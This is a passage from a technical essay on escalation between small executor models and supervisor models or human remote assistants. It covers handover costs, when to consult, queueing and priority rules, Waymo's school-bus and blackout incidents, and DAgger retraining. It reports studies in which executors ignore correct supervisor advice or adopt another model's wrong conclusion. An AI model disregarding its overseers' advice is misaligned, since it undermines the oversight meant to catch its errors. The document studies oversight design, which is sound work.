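If the executor sends its full record, it doesn't have to judge what matters, but the supervisor has to read all of it at the supervisor's own token price. Course slides from UT Austin list autumn 2026 prices for Sonnet, which can supervise Haiku, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Suppose Haiku consults Sonnet three times, when the record is 20,000, 60,000 and 100,000 tokens long. Sonnet reads 180,000 tokens in total, which costs 54 cents. If it writes 1,600 tokens each time, including its reasoning, the writing adds about 7 cents. At these prices, reading costs more than writing when the record is more than five times as long as the supervisor's output.

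Caching reduces the cost of rereading the record by reusing the computation from earlier readings. Storing that computation costs extra, so Anthropic recommends caching only for conversations with three or more consultations. In Claude Code, the supervisor processes the whole record from scratch at each consultation, according to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*.

A shorter handover can improve the result and reduce the cost. In programming tests, Ganz and colleagues varied what the large model received when it took over from the small one.

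| What the large model received | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna, then Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Edited files and full record | 69.2% solved, $1.61 | 67.5% solved, $0.36 |
| Edited files and small model's summary | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 |
| Edited files and large model's own summary | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 |
| Edited files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| Original task only | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 |

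The full record gave the worst results in both families, though the summaries were only slightly better. The small model's summary was the cheapest handover, but restarting solved the most tasks.

The opposite was true when the large model started the task and the small one finished it. Withholding the large model's record lowered the success rate from 65.6% to 60.9% for the Claude models and from 81.0% to 75.4% for the GPT models. A supervisor that takes over a programming task and then returns it should therefore probably send back its record along with the files. This is an inference, because Ganz and colleagues tested only one switch per task.

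Short conversations are less sensitive to a change of model. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) switched models for the final answer in conversations about a supplied passage. The worst switch lowered the score by about 0.04, and switches between GPT-5 models made almost no difference. The new model had access to the passage, so it depended less on the earlier model's output.

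An operator can also shorten what the supervisor sends back. In *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026), the large model writes only the opening of an answer, and the small model continues from there. The operator has to predict how long an opening each question needs, and a predicted length of zero means the small model can answer the question alone.

### When the executor asks for advice

Anthropic lets the executor choose when to consult the supervisor, but gives it instructions about timing. For programming, it suggests telling the executor to look through the relevant files, then consult the supervisor before changing anything. The executor should ask again if errors recur, if it is considering a new approach, and when it believes it has finished. Before that last consultation it should save its work, in case the session ends while it waits. With these instructions, executors typically ask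 two or three times per task.

Stricter instructions about when to consult the supervisor help on some tasks and hurt on others. Requiring Haiku to consult the supervisor before its first change to a file raised its success rate by about 7.5 percentage points on Anthropic's internal programming benchmark. A similar rule lowered accuracy by about 4 points on a web-browsing benchmark. Anthropic also tried reminding executors to ask at their second step. On tasks where they would normally have waited until the seventh step or later, performance was 3 to 4 points lower with the reminder, perhaps because the supervisor had so little to read.

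Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its supervisor scored 2.7 points higher than Sonnet alone on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software repairs in nine programming languages, at 11.9% lower cost. Both this result and Haiku's gain on BrowseComp are the vendor's own. The two programming setups also differed in more than access to advice, because Sonnet alone could reason at length before acting, while the pair ran with that feature off and with Anthropic's suggested instructions. Some of the saving may therefore have come from shorter reasoning.

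*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) provides outside evidence for the same arrangement with Google's models. Gemini 3 Flash could consult Gemini 3.1 Pro up to four times per task, and the paper compared ways of choosing when to consult it. The table shows the results for 50 software repairs, averaged over three runs.

| When the small model gets advice | Solved | Total cost |
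|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| At random moments | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| When the model coordinating the task asks for it | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| At every opportunity, up to the limit | 34.0% | $21.39 |
| At moments based on Anthropic's recommendations | 41.3% | $21.50 |
| When a learned rule calls for it | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| Large model does all the work | 62.0% | $45.90 |

The coordinating model asked for help less than once every two tasks, and usually late. The learned rule depends only on the stage of the task, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the small model has already had advice. These factors give 24 possible situations, and training on 50 tasks determined which situations justified the cost of a consultation.

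Its lead over the rule based on Anthropic's recommendations could be due to chance with so few tasks, and the two tied on a set of command-line tasks. Both rules beat random timing by a wider margin, which is better evidence that the timing of advice matters. An operator without training data could start with the recommended moments rather than leave the decision entirely to the model.

### Whether the executor uses the advice

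Advice helps only if the executor follows it, and under the learned rule, 58% of the software repairs that still failed did so mainly because the executor ignored advice. A language model classified the failures, and people who checked a sample confirmed that the executor had received relevant advice and not acted on it.

The escalation threshold depends on whether executors follow the supervisor's advice, so q in the cost rule must be the chance that the final result is right, not the chance that the advice is right. Suppose the supervisor gives right advice on 95% of escalated tasks, and the executor succeeds on 85% of the tasks with right advice and 20% of those with wrong advice. The success rate after escalation is then 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 0.82, which lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.77.

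Executors also follow bad advice. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion, worded as an opinion rather than an order, to tasks from six benchmarks. On a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell only from 67.9% to 61.7%. Warning the models about misleading suggestions helped only partly. The suggestions appeared to come from users, so the effect of bad advice from a supervisor could be larger or smaller.

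*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) found cases where a model cited the correct evidence in its reasoning but still adopted another model's wrong conclusion. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models responded to labels of authority, but this did not reliably improve their answers. Anthropic's suggested instructions describe the supervisor as a stronger reviewer, which could make an executor more willing to accept the supervisor's mistakes as well as its good advice.

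A model that does its own work well may still be a poor adviser. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) had the large model Kimi K3 advise Qwen 3.8 27B on customer-service tasks. Qwen's success rate rose from 50.3% to 59.7% on the shop tasks but fell from 74.4% to 62.5% on the airline tasks. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to advise, rewarding it when the executor succeeded. On questions that require combining several facts, this small adviser raised Qwen's success rate from 46.6% to 55.9%, while Kimi K3's advice lowered it to 41.1%. An operator should therefore test a supervisor by the results of the executors it advises.

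Advice also adds to the executor's work, because the executor has to read it at every later step and do whatever it recommends. On a finance benchmark in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), advice tailored to each question raised the cost per question by 23%. The advised agent still scored higher and cost 37% less than the same agent at a high-effort setting.

Letting the executor reject advice helps only if it can tell good advice from bad. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, an executor that rejects a tenth of the good advice puts 9.5% of escalated tasks at risk, while rejecting all the bad advice would rescue at most 5%. The executor should therefore reject advice only for a specific reason, such as a recommended step that failed or a file that contradicts the advice.

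Anthropic's suggested instructions take this approach. Under them, an executor should not reject advice just because its own test passed, since the test may not cover the supervisor's concern. If the evidence and the advice conflict, the executor should describe the conflict and ask again. The supervisor may then notice something it missed, but the second reply comes from the same model and may repeat the mistake.

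### Remote assistance for vehicles

Driverless vehicles show more clearly how the supervisor's powers affect delay and responsibility. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people assist their vehicles remotely. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, does not allow remote control. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the company's remote assistants can only give information or advice, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody replies, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

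Waymo's assistants also give advice, and only when a robotaxi requests it. According to Waymo's letter, a reply takes seconds on average, and the car stays in control and keeps working on the problem in the meantime. The car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers. Because it doesn't have to wait for a reply, it can ask early, even when it is confident enough to proceed. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a high-speed road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

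Tesla gives its operators more power. They can change a car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph. The purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

At Motional and May Mobility, the vehicle can propose a plan, which the assistant approves or replaces with another suggestion. Approving a plan is quicker than working one out, but an assistant who sees the vehicle's plan first may accept it too readily.

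Delay matters most when the remote person is driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 8.7 metres at 65 mph, which is a good reason for a low speed limit. The companies that disclosed their average one-way delays reported figures from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and Tesla gave no figure. When the vehicle drives itself and can wait safely, a delay this long mostly means a longer wait.

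Responsibility also depends on whether the human drives or only advises. An operator who takes the controls has to avoid collisions, and so needs a current view of the road and practice with the controls. When an assistant only advises, the vehicle is still responsible for manoeuvring safely, but the assistant is responsible for the accuracy of the advice. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. None would disclose how often its vehicles ask for help, so outsiders cannot judge how much the vehicles depend on correct answers.

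### A wrong answer about a school bus

An incident in Austin, Texas, tested that assurance. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. No crash occurred, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

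The assistant's mistake does not explain the whole school-bus problem. Waymo had already recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars could pass a school bus after slowing or stopping for it. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall update was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The NTSB's preliminary report confirms a wrong answer from an assistant only in the January case.

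A vehicle that can reject advice is protected against dangers it can detect for itself. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Being able to reject advice also helps when the advice is out of date or when an intruder sends a dangerous instruction. It gives much less protection when the executor has asked about something it cannot determine itself. The car in Austin could have checked that the road ahead was clear, but that would not have settled whether the law required it to wait.

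A calculation with invented numbers shows how an executor could handle such an answer. Suppose the car estimates a 70% chance that the bus's signals are active, and assistants answer this question correctly 98% of the time. The initial odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. A "No" multiplies them by 0.02/0.98, which lowers the chance to 4.5%, so the answer is probably right. But if passing a bus with active signals does $500 of harm and waiting costs $1, driving on costs about $23 on average, so the car should still wait.

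A second "No" from another assistant would lower the chance to 0.1% and the expected harm to about 50 cents, so driving on would become the cheaper choice. A single "Yes" would keep the car waiting. This assumes the assistants make mistakes independently. Two people looking at the same unclear picture could easily make the same mistake, so the second should have a fresh view and not see the first answer.

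The same precaution makes sense for an executor about to delete a database on its supervisor's advice. Asking a person or a model from another developer, or checking which programs still use the database, would give the executor better grounds to go ahead than asking the supervisor again.

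## Matching escalations to the supervisor's capacity

An escalation threshold also determines how much work reaches the supervisor. With a threshold of 0.90, the fleet's executors escalate 10% of their 6,000 tasks an hour. At 20 seconds each, those 600 cases are too many for one supervisor, so suppose the owner runs four in parallel, which can handle 720 cases an hour. The cost rule doesn't include that limit. If the work became harder and the escalation rate rose to 20% at the same threshold, the executors would escalate 1,200 cases an hour, more than the four supervisors could handle.

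### Fan-out

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who study how people work with robots, estimated fan-out from how long an executor can work before it needs attention (neglect time) and how long the supervisor then spends on it (interaction time).

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Each of the fleet's executors does 30 tasks an hour and escalates three of them, or one every 20 minutes. The neglect time is 1,180 seconds and the interaction time is 20 seconds, so the fan-out is 1,200/20 = 60. Four supervisors could therefore serve 240 executors, more than the fleet's 200. At an escalation rate of 20%, each executor would need help every ten minutes. The fan-out would drop to 30, and four supervisors could serve only 120 executors.

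A human supervisor also needs time to understand each new case. If that took 10 seconds, the interaction time would be 30 seconds and the fan-out 40, too low for four people to serve the fleet. Shortening the interaction is often a safer way to raise fan-out than lowering the escalation rate. Halving either one doubles the fan-out, but shorter interactions don't add silent errors if the answers stay as good.

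The figures in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) work out to about 43 robotaxis per assistant on duty, though not all the cars are on the road at once. Like any fan-out, this is an average, so it doesn't show what happens when several executors need help at the same time.

### Why waits grow before capacity runs out

Agner Krarup Erlang developed a formula for such waits in telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. The formula, now called Erlang C, applies when several servers share one queue. It has three inputs: the number of supervisors c, the mean time per case s, and the average number of busy supervisors a. The fleet's 600 cases an hour take 12,000 seconds of work, so a = 12,000/3,600, or about 3.33.

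The chance that a new case finds every supervisor busy is

C = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + X), where X = (a^c/c!) × c/(c − a),

and the mean wait is

C × s/(c − a).

For the fleet, C is 0.66 and the mean wait is 0.66 × 20/0.67, or about 20 seconds. The table gives the results for other escalation rates.

| Escalation rate | Cases an hour | Time four supervisors are busy | Mean wait with four | Mean wait with five |
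|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 480 | 67% | 6 seconds | 1 second |
| 10% | 600 | 83% | 20 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 11.5% | 690 | 96% | 109 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 20% | 1,200 | 100% | Backlog grows by 480 cases an hour | Backlog grows by 300 cases an hour |

When the escalation rate rises from 10% to 11.5%, the supervisors' work increases by 15%, but the mean wait more than quintuples. The share of cases that wait more than a minute rises from 9% to 55%. Waits grow this much because escalations arrive in random clusters, and the spare capacity that supervisors use to clear them shrinks from 17% to 4%. A small change in the threshold, or in the difficulty of the work, can therefore make waits much longer.

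At a 20% escalation rate, the backlog grows by 480 cases an hour only if executors set their escalated cases aside and start new tasks. If each executor waits for its answer instead, the queue cannot exceed 200 cases. But the supervisors still answer only 720 cases an hour, so the fleet completes 3,600 tasks an hour instead of 6,000.

Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that every case waits until it is answered, and that handling times vary widely around their mean. If every case took exactly 20 seconds, waits would be about half as long. The independence assumption matters more. If a shared database fails and all 200 executors escalate at once, four supervisors would need nearly 17 minutes to answer them, with an average wait of about eight minutes. The hourly total could still be well below 720, so an operator who planned from hourly averages would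 not expect the delay.

### Whom to serve first

When cases are waiting, the supervisor needs a better rule than order of arrival. If it can't reach all of them in time, it should start with the case where each second of attention avoids the largest expected loss:

(q − p) × L / seconds needed.

Here are three invented cases, with the supervisor right 95% of the time on each.

| Case | Executor's chance of being right | Cost of an error | Time needed | Expected loss avoided | Per second |
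|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large payment | 0.85 | $20 | 20 seconds | $2.00 | 10 cents |
| Ordinary invoice | 0.50 | $2 | 20 seconds | $0.90 | 4.5 cents |
| Tangled invoice | 0.30 | $2 | 65 seconds | $1.30 | 2 cents |

The large payment should go first, even though its executor is the most confident. Handling the three escalations from lowest confidence to highest would reverse the correct order.

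If the supervisor will eventually reach every case and only the delay costs money, it should instead rank cases by the cost per second of waiting divided by the time the supervisor needs to handle them. Under either rule, a slow case with little at stake could wait indefinitely while higher-ranked cases keep arriving. The operator can prevent this by setting a maximum wait, after which the case moves to the front of the queue or the executor declines it.

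*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested rules of this kind in a simulation with ten supervisors, who could each help one robot at a time, and 100 robots that shared one policy. At every step, the software gives each robot a priority score and sends any free supervisor to the robot with the highest score. A supervisor stays for at least five steps, which prevents it from jumping back and forth between robots. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free.

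Their preferred rule helps robots in this order:

1. robots that have failed and can't continue, such as a walking robot that has fallen over
2. robots in unfamiliar situations, where the policy is uncertain
3. robots at high risk of failing soon

For an initial period, the rule leaves failed robots where they are so that the supervisor can steer the others, which produces demonstrations for retraining the policy. Picking up a failed robot is less useful while its policy is poor, because it is likely to fall again.

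Hoque and colleagues measured "return on human effort", the number of successes divided by the time supervisors spent helping, scaled by the ratio of supervisors to robots. Their rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives, which included random allocation and a fleet version of ThriftyDAgger. It also completed the most tasks in all three simulations: a humanoid and a four-legged robot walking, and a robotic hand turning a cube.

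The evidence is weaker than that ratio suggests. The simulated supervisors were trained programs that never got tired and took no time to switch between robots. In the cube task, the rule's lead was smaller and it caused more failures than some alternatives, perhaps because promptly reset robots soon dropped the cube again. In a test with real equipment, two people supervised four robot arms pushing blocks, and the rule won by only a small margin. People often choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so a policy trained on their choices appears uncertain when it doesn't need help.

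Hoque and colleagues also varied the number of supervisors from one to 50. In the walking tasks, a single supervisor spent all its time picking up robots, which fell faster than it could reset them. Ten supervisors gave the highest return on effort. Larger numbers completed more tasks, but 25 supervisors did nearly as well as 50. Return on effort leaves out the value of a success and the cost of a supervisor, and the best number for an owner depends on both.

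All these rules need someone to define what makes a robot urgent. Swamy and colleagues learned a definition from the operator's behaviour. They let a person watch four simulated robots and choose which one to control. They trained a model on these choices to score how much each robot needed the person, then used it to pick among twelve robots, too many for one person to watch.

Their model compares the robots with one another, because an operator may leave a robot that needs help alone when another needs it more. In a test with a simulated operator, the model picked the robot the operator would have picked 79% of the time. A simpler model, which treated every robot left alone as not needing help, did so 32% of the time.

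In the study with twelve people, the software switched the operator to a new robot every 15 steps. An earlier version only highlighted the suggested robot and left the choice to the operator, but pilot users found this confusing. The method is useful when nobody can quantify how serious a robot's trouble is, but it copies the operator's habits. One participant's model tended to select robots near the goal and another's tended to select robots near health packs, because the robots each person had trained tended to fail there.

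### Thresholds that follow the queue

Each escalated case makes later cases wait longer. In the fleet with four supervisors, one more case an hour adds about 3 minutes of waiting across all cases when the escalation rate is 10%. At 11.5%, it adds about 48 minutes. If w is the cost of this extra waiting, the threshold becomes

q − (g + w)/L.

Suppose each minute of waiting costs one cent. At an escalation rate of 10%, the threshold falls slightly, from 0.90 to about 0.89. At 11.5%, it falls to 0.95 − ($0.10 + $0.48)/$2, or 0.66. A task with p = 0.80 is therefore worth escalating at the 10% rate but not at 11.5%. A lower threshold also shortens the queue, so the owner would end up with a threshold somewhere between 0.66 and 0.90.

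Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that sends cases to a shared queue for human experts with limited time. They prove that the best rule is to escalate when the model's confidence is below a threshold that falls as the queue grows and rises when the experts work faster. In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for an escalation and 0.03 for each step a case spends in the queue. Ignoring the queue would give a threshold of 0.75, but the best threshold never exceeds 0.69, even when the queue is empty. Once eight cases are waiting, the queue is full and the model has to keep its answer.

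They also consider a system that learns while it runs. It gets no feedback on the cases it keeps and delayed feedback on the cases it escalates. If a few lucky results make the model look reliable at some confidence level, the system stops escalating cases at that level and so gets no feedback that could correct the error. To prevent this, the system uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough expert answers have come in.

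Saketos and colleagues tested this with small Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of medical exam questions, using agreement among 20 answers as the confidence score. On the medical questions, where the score carried little information, even unanimous answers from the larger model were right only 79% of the time. There, a version that treated the score as a true probability incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as their best learning method. That version was competitive on the mathematics problems, where the score was more informative. The experts in these tests were simulated and always right.

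Real supervisors can become less accurate as they get busier. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's accuracy as a function of how much work they have already done, and sets both a minimum and a maximum workload. If the fleet's supervisors were people whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% late in a shift, the threshold should fall from 0.90 to 0.80, even with no queue.

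When supervisors have different strengths, each may need its own workload limit. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns during operation which kinds of task each agent is good at, while holding each agent to a long-run share of the work. A single spending limit for the whole system could still let every case go to one cheap and capable agent.

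### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time, many cars reached dark signals within the same few hours. The requests formed a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

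Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most of them could evidently handle the situation much of the time. But KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, describes the same data as nearly 1,600 stoppages. The figure seems more likely to count stoppages than cars, since Fortune put Waymo's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds and one car could stop several times. Either way, the total covers the whole outage, and the cars did not all stop at once.

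The delays also affected people outside the cars. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's line for emergency services. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, at least three cars directly hindered emergency crews. They delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's staff and tow trucks had to retrieve about 60 cars, and emergency workers moved two. The company paused its service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

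Waymo attributes the disruption to the size of the outage and the spike in requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, denied that the location of its assistants, half of whom work in the Philippines, had mattered. He said the company analyses demand closely and can bring in more assistants when needed. In its letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says it plans staffing from past requests by city and time of day, together with expected trips and mileage. If one of its four centres fails, the others take over its work. These measures cover predictable demand and the loss of a centre, but a blackout causes a jump in requests across the whole fleet that past averages don't predict.

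A shortage of assistants may not be the whole explanation. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, but it has not said how many were working on the night of the blackout. At 30 seconds per request, 70 people could answer 8,400 requests an hour, more than the number of dark signals the cars crossed all day. So requests must have taken much longer than usual, or few assistants were available and certified to answer them, or the system distributed the requests badly.

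Smith, a legal scholar, raised the last possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* within days of the blackout. He has seen companies in this industry with poor systems for ranking, assigning and reassigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a lack of staff alone would. He had no inside knowledge of Waymo's system and presented the possibility as speculation. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant may then have to free one particular car before any of the rest can move, and a system that treats every car separately won't identify it. The expected loss avoided by helping that car should include the delay to all the cars behind it.

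Smith also criticizes the fallback, since stopping in a lane of traffic, where a human driver would not, is a poor way to wait for help. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. He warned that thousands of stationary robotaxis could block the roads in an earthquake.

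Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars don't need to contact an assistant at each dark signal. It has also introduced a system for ranking operational problems and improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, though it would not tell the city how many people it had added. Since July 2026, California law has required operators of driverless vehicles to provide a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds.

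The fix for dark signals did not prevent other difficulties from affecting many cars at once. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a letter from the mayor saying that robotaxis stood still in traffic lanes after the city's fireworks on 4 July 2026. The mayor wanted Waymo to prove that it could handle such events before deploying cars at them. Waymo replied that it had successfully served several of the city's largest events. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November several robotaxis caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets, and that the company paused its service. None of these reports attributes the later jams to a backlog of requests.

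Five days after the floods, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service before the next storm arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) quotes the company calling the decision proactive. The pause was close to what Koopman had recommended, though a forecast storm gives much more warning than a fire at a substation.

### Preparing for a surge

An operator should choose a fallback that remains safe when many executors use it at once and for a long time. This requires knowing how many executors can use it together, and for how long. A robotaxi waiting in a lane is only a nuisance until enough others do the same, and fifty can block a district. Pulling over is better, but kerb space can run out. Holding a payment for a minute does little harm, but if the fleet escalated 20% of its tasks all night, it would be holding 3,840 payments after eight hours.

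Time limits stop executors from waiting indefinitely. When the limit expires, the executor could keep its own answer, decline the task or move to a safer fallback. Waymo's cars avoid many waits because they usually solve the problem before an assistant answers. A surge in requests can make many limits expire together, so executors act alone just when conditions are most unusual. Expired requests should also leave the queue, or the supervisor will spend time on questions that no longer matter. Executors that ask again should wait for a random and increasing interval, because repeated requests would otherwise lengthen the queue.

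Merging identical requests can reduce each supervisor's workload far more than adding supervisors. If 200 executors ask about the same failed database, one 20-second answer can replace 200 separate answers that would take four supervisors 1,000 seconds each. But every executor then depends on that one answer, and cases that look identical may differ in ways that matter. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic at some intersections, where treating the dark signal as a four-way stop would have been wrong. A shared answer should therefore state the conditions and area it applies to, expire after a set time, and go to a few executors before the rest.

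Lowering the threshold under load keeps the queue short but lets more silent errors through. The calculation for lowering it relies on p, and a surge often comes from an event that the executors have rarely seen, so their scores may be too high. It is safer to lower the threshold only for tasks where errors are minor and reversible. The operator should also change it gradually, because if every executor lowers its threshold when the queue is long and raises it when the queue is short, the supervisor may alternate between idleness and overload.

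When salaried supervisors are idle, having them check another case adds no cost, so g is close to zero and the fleet's threshold can rise towards 0.95. They also find errors in cases that the executors would otherwise have kept. But people still need breaks, and constantly checking easy cases could make them less attentive to hard ones.

Reserve capacity handles ordinary fluctuations well. A fifth supervisor cuts the fleet's mean wait from 20 seconds to 4 at a 10% escalation rate, and from 109 seconds to 8 at 11.5%. It helps much less when a shared event makes many executors escalate at once. Answering all 200 executors within a minute would take 67 supervisors, most of which would be idle on a normal day. If the executors escalate the same question, merging their requests costs less than adding supervisors. If their questions differ, the operator may have to give out less work until the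 queue has cleared, as Waymo did by pausing its service. Pausing too readily leaves customers without a service they may need in an emergency, so the operator should decide in advance how long the queue must be to justify a pause.

### When the supervisor is a model

A model supervisor avoids some of these limits because the owner can add copies within minutes instead of hiring and training people. An owner who pays only for the cases handled also has no reason to keep every copy busy, and so can keep queues short. The advice on fallbacks, priorities, time limits and merged requests still applies, because the provider may be unavailable or restrict the owner's usage.

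Providers usually limit the number of requests or tokens a customer can send each minute, and all copies of the supervisor on the same account share that limit. Suppose the executors can send the supervisor 1 million tokens a minute and each handover contains 60,000. The supervisor can then accept about 1,000 cases an hour, however many copies are running. If the executors escalated 20% of 6,000 tasks an hour, 1,200 cases would arrive and the backlog would grow by 200 an hour. Cutting each handover to 30,000 tokens would double the capacity and let the supervisor clear the backlog.

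A budget also limits escalations. At ten cents each, $1,440 a day would pay for exactly 600 an hour. At twice the normal rate, the money would run out after 12 hours, leaving the executors without a supervisor for the rest of the day. The owner could reserve part of the budget for cases where errors are expensive and lower the threshold for the others as the money runs down. A separate limit on each executor would also keep one stuck in a loop from using up the whole fleet's budget.

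## How a supervisor rewrites its executors' policies

When a supervisor answers an escalation, it settles only that case, and the executors will escalate the next one like it. Suppose the fleet's 200 executors escalate every payment that covers two invoices, because the amount matches neither. The supervisor then handles the same problem many times an hour, at ten cents each time. Changing the executors' shared policy could remove most of those escalations and shorten the queue for everything else.

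An escalation helps locate a gap in the policy because it provides an example of the difficulty along with the supervisor's answer. But some escalations are needless, and preventing them requires a better confidence score or threshold. Others must always reach the supervisor, such as when company rules require approval for large refunds. Silent errors found in audits also reveal gaps in the policy.

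The supervisor can change four parts of a policy.

| What changes | When the fleet gets it | Can people read the change? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | After retraining and installation, often hours or days | No, only the training examples and the resulting behaviour | Reload the old weights |
| Instructions or notes | At each executor's next task | Yes | Restore the old text |
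| Code | When executors next load the script | Yes, with programming skills | Restore the old version |
| Escalation rule | Almost at once, if it is a number or a list | Yes, though its effect is hard to predict without data | Restore the old rule |

### Retraining on the supervisor's corrections

The simplest way to train an executor is to record the supervisor at work and train the executor to copy it. But a good supervisor rarely gets into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. After its first mistake, the executor may face a situation its training never covered and is then likely to make another.

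*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how fast these errors can grow. If a copied policy errs with probability ε at each step along the expert's path, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average in a task of T steps. This is roughly because the first mistake can come at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the average can be as high as 10 mistakes per task, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes.

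Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains on a record of what the expert did in each situation.
2. The learner does the task, making its own mistakes.
3. The expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken.
4. The learner retrains on all the examples collected so far, old and new.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 several times, the operator keeps the version that does best on a validation test.

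The learner now gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows as uTε instead of T²ε. Here ε is the lowest error rate that any available policy could achieve on the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the shortfall if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small when the expert can correct a mistake within a few steps, but it can be as large as T when the mistake is irreversible, and uTε is then no better than T²ε.

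In a racing game where the kart can fall off the track, a learner trained with DAgger never fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each. A learner that only copied the expert's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were all much alike. In a Super Mario game, the copying learner often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free.

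More data alone could explain some of the gains from later rounds, so the fairest comparison gives DAgger and expert-only recording the same amount. *DreamVLA* (2026) compared them on a simulated humanoid robot, with 800 recorded runs for each method. Three rounds of DAgger led to higher success rates than expert-only recordings on all four tasks: 54% against 0%, 60% against 54%, 69% against 57%, and 18% against 0%.

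Labelling every situation is laborious, at about 1,000 labels for each lap of the racing game. Many recent robot systems instead let a person take over when the robot fails, and train on what the person did. *RePO-VLA* (2026) warns against copying the robot's steps that led to the failure. Yet on two household tasks in *Pixel-UMI* (2026), after two rounds, a robot trained on complete corrected runs got 80% of the way through on average, compared with 70% for one trained on the corrections alone. A sensible compromise is to keep the robot's successful work and discard the steps that caused a failure.

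*Recova* (Liu, Cheng et al., 2026) takes roughly that approach and splits the supervisor's job between a model and a person. Gemini 3.8 Flash watches the cameras at four robot workstations and decides whether each robot is making progress. If a robot has disturbed the scene, for example by knocking over a tile, a separate recovery policy tries to restore it. If that policy hasn't been trained on the problem, or its attempt fails, a person demonstrates what to do. After each round, the task policy retrains on successful runs and human task demonstrations, and the recovery policy retrains on successful recoveries and human recovery demonstrations.

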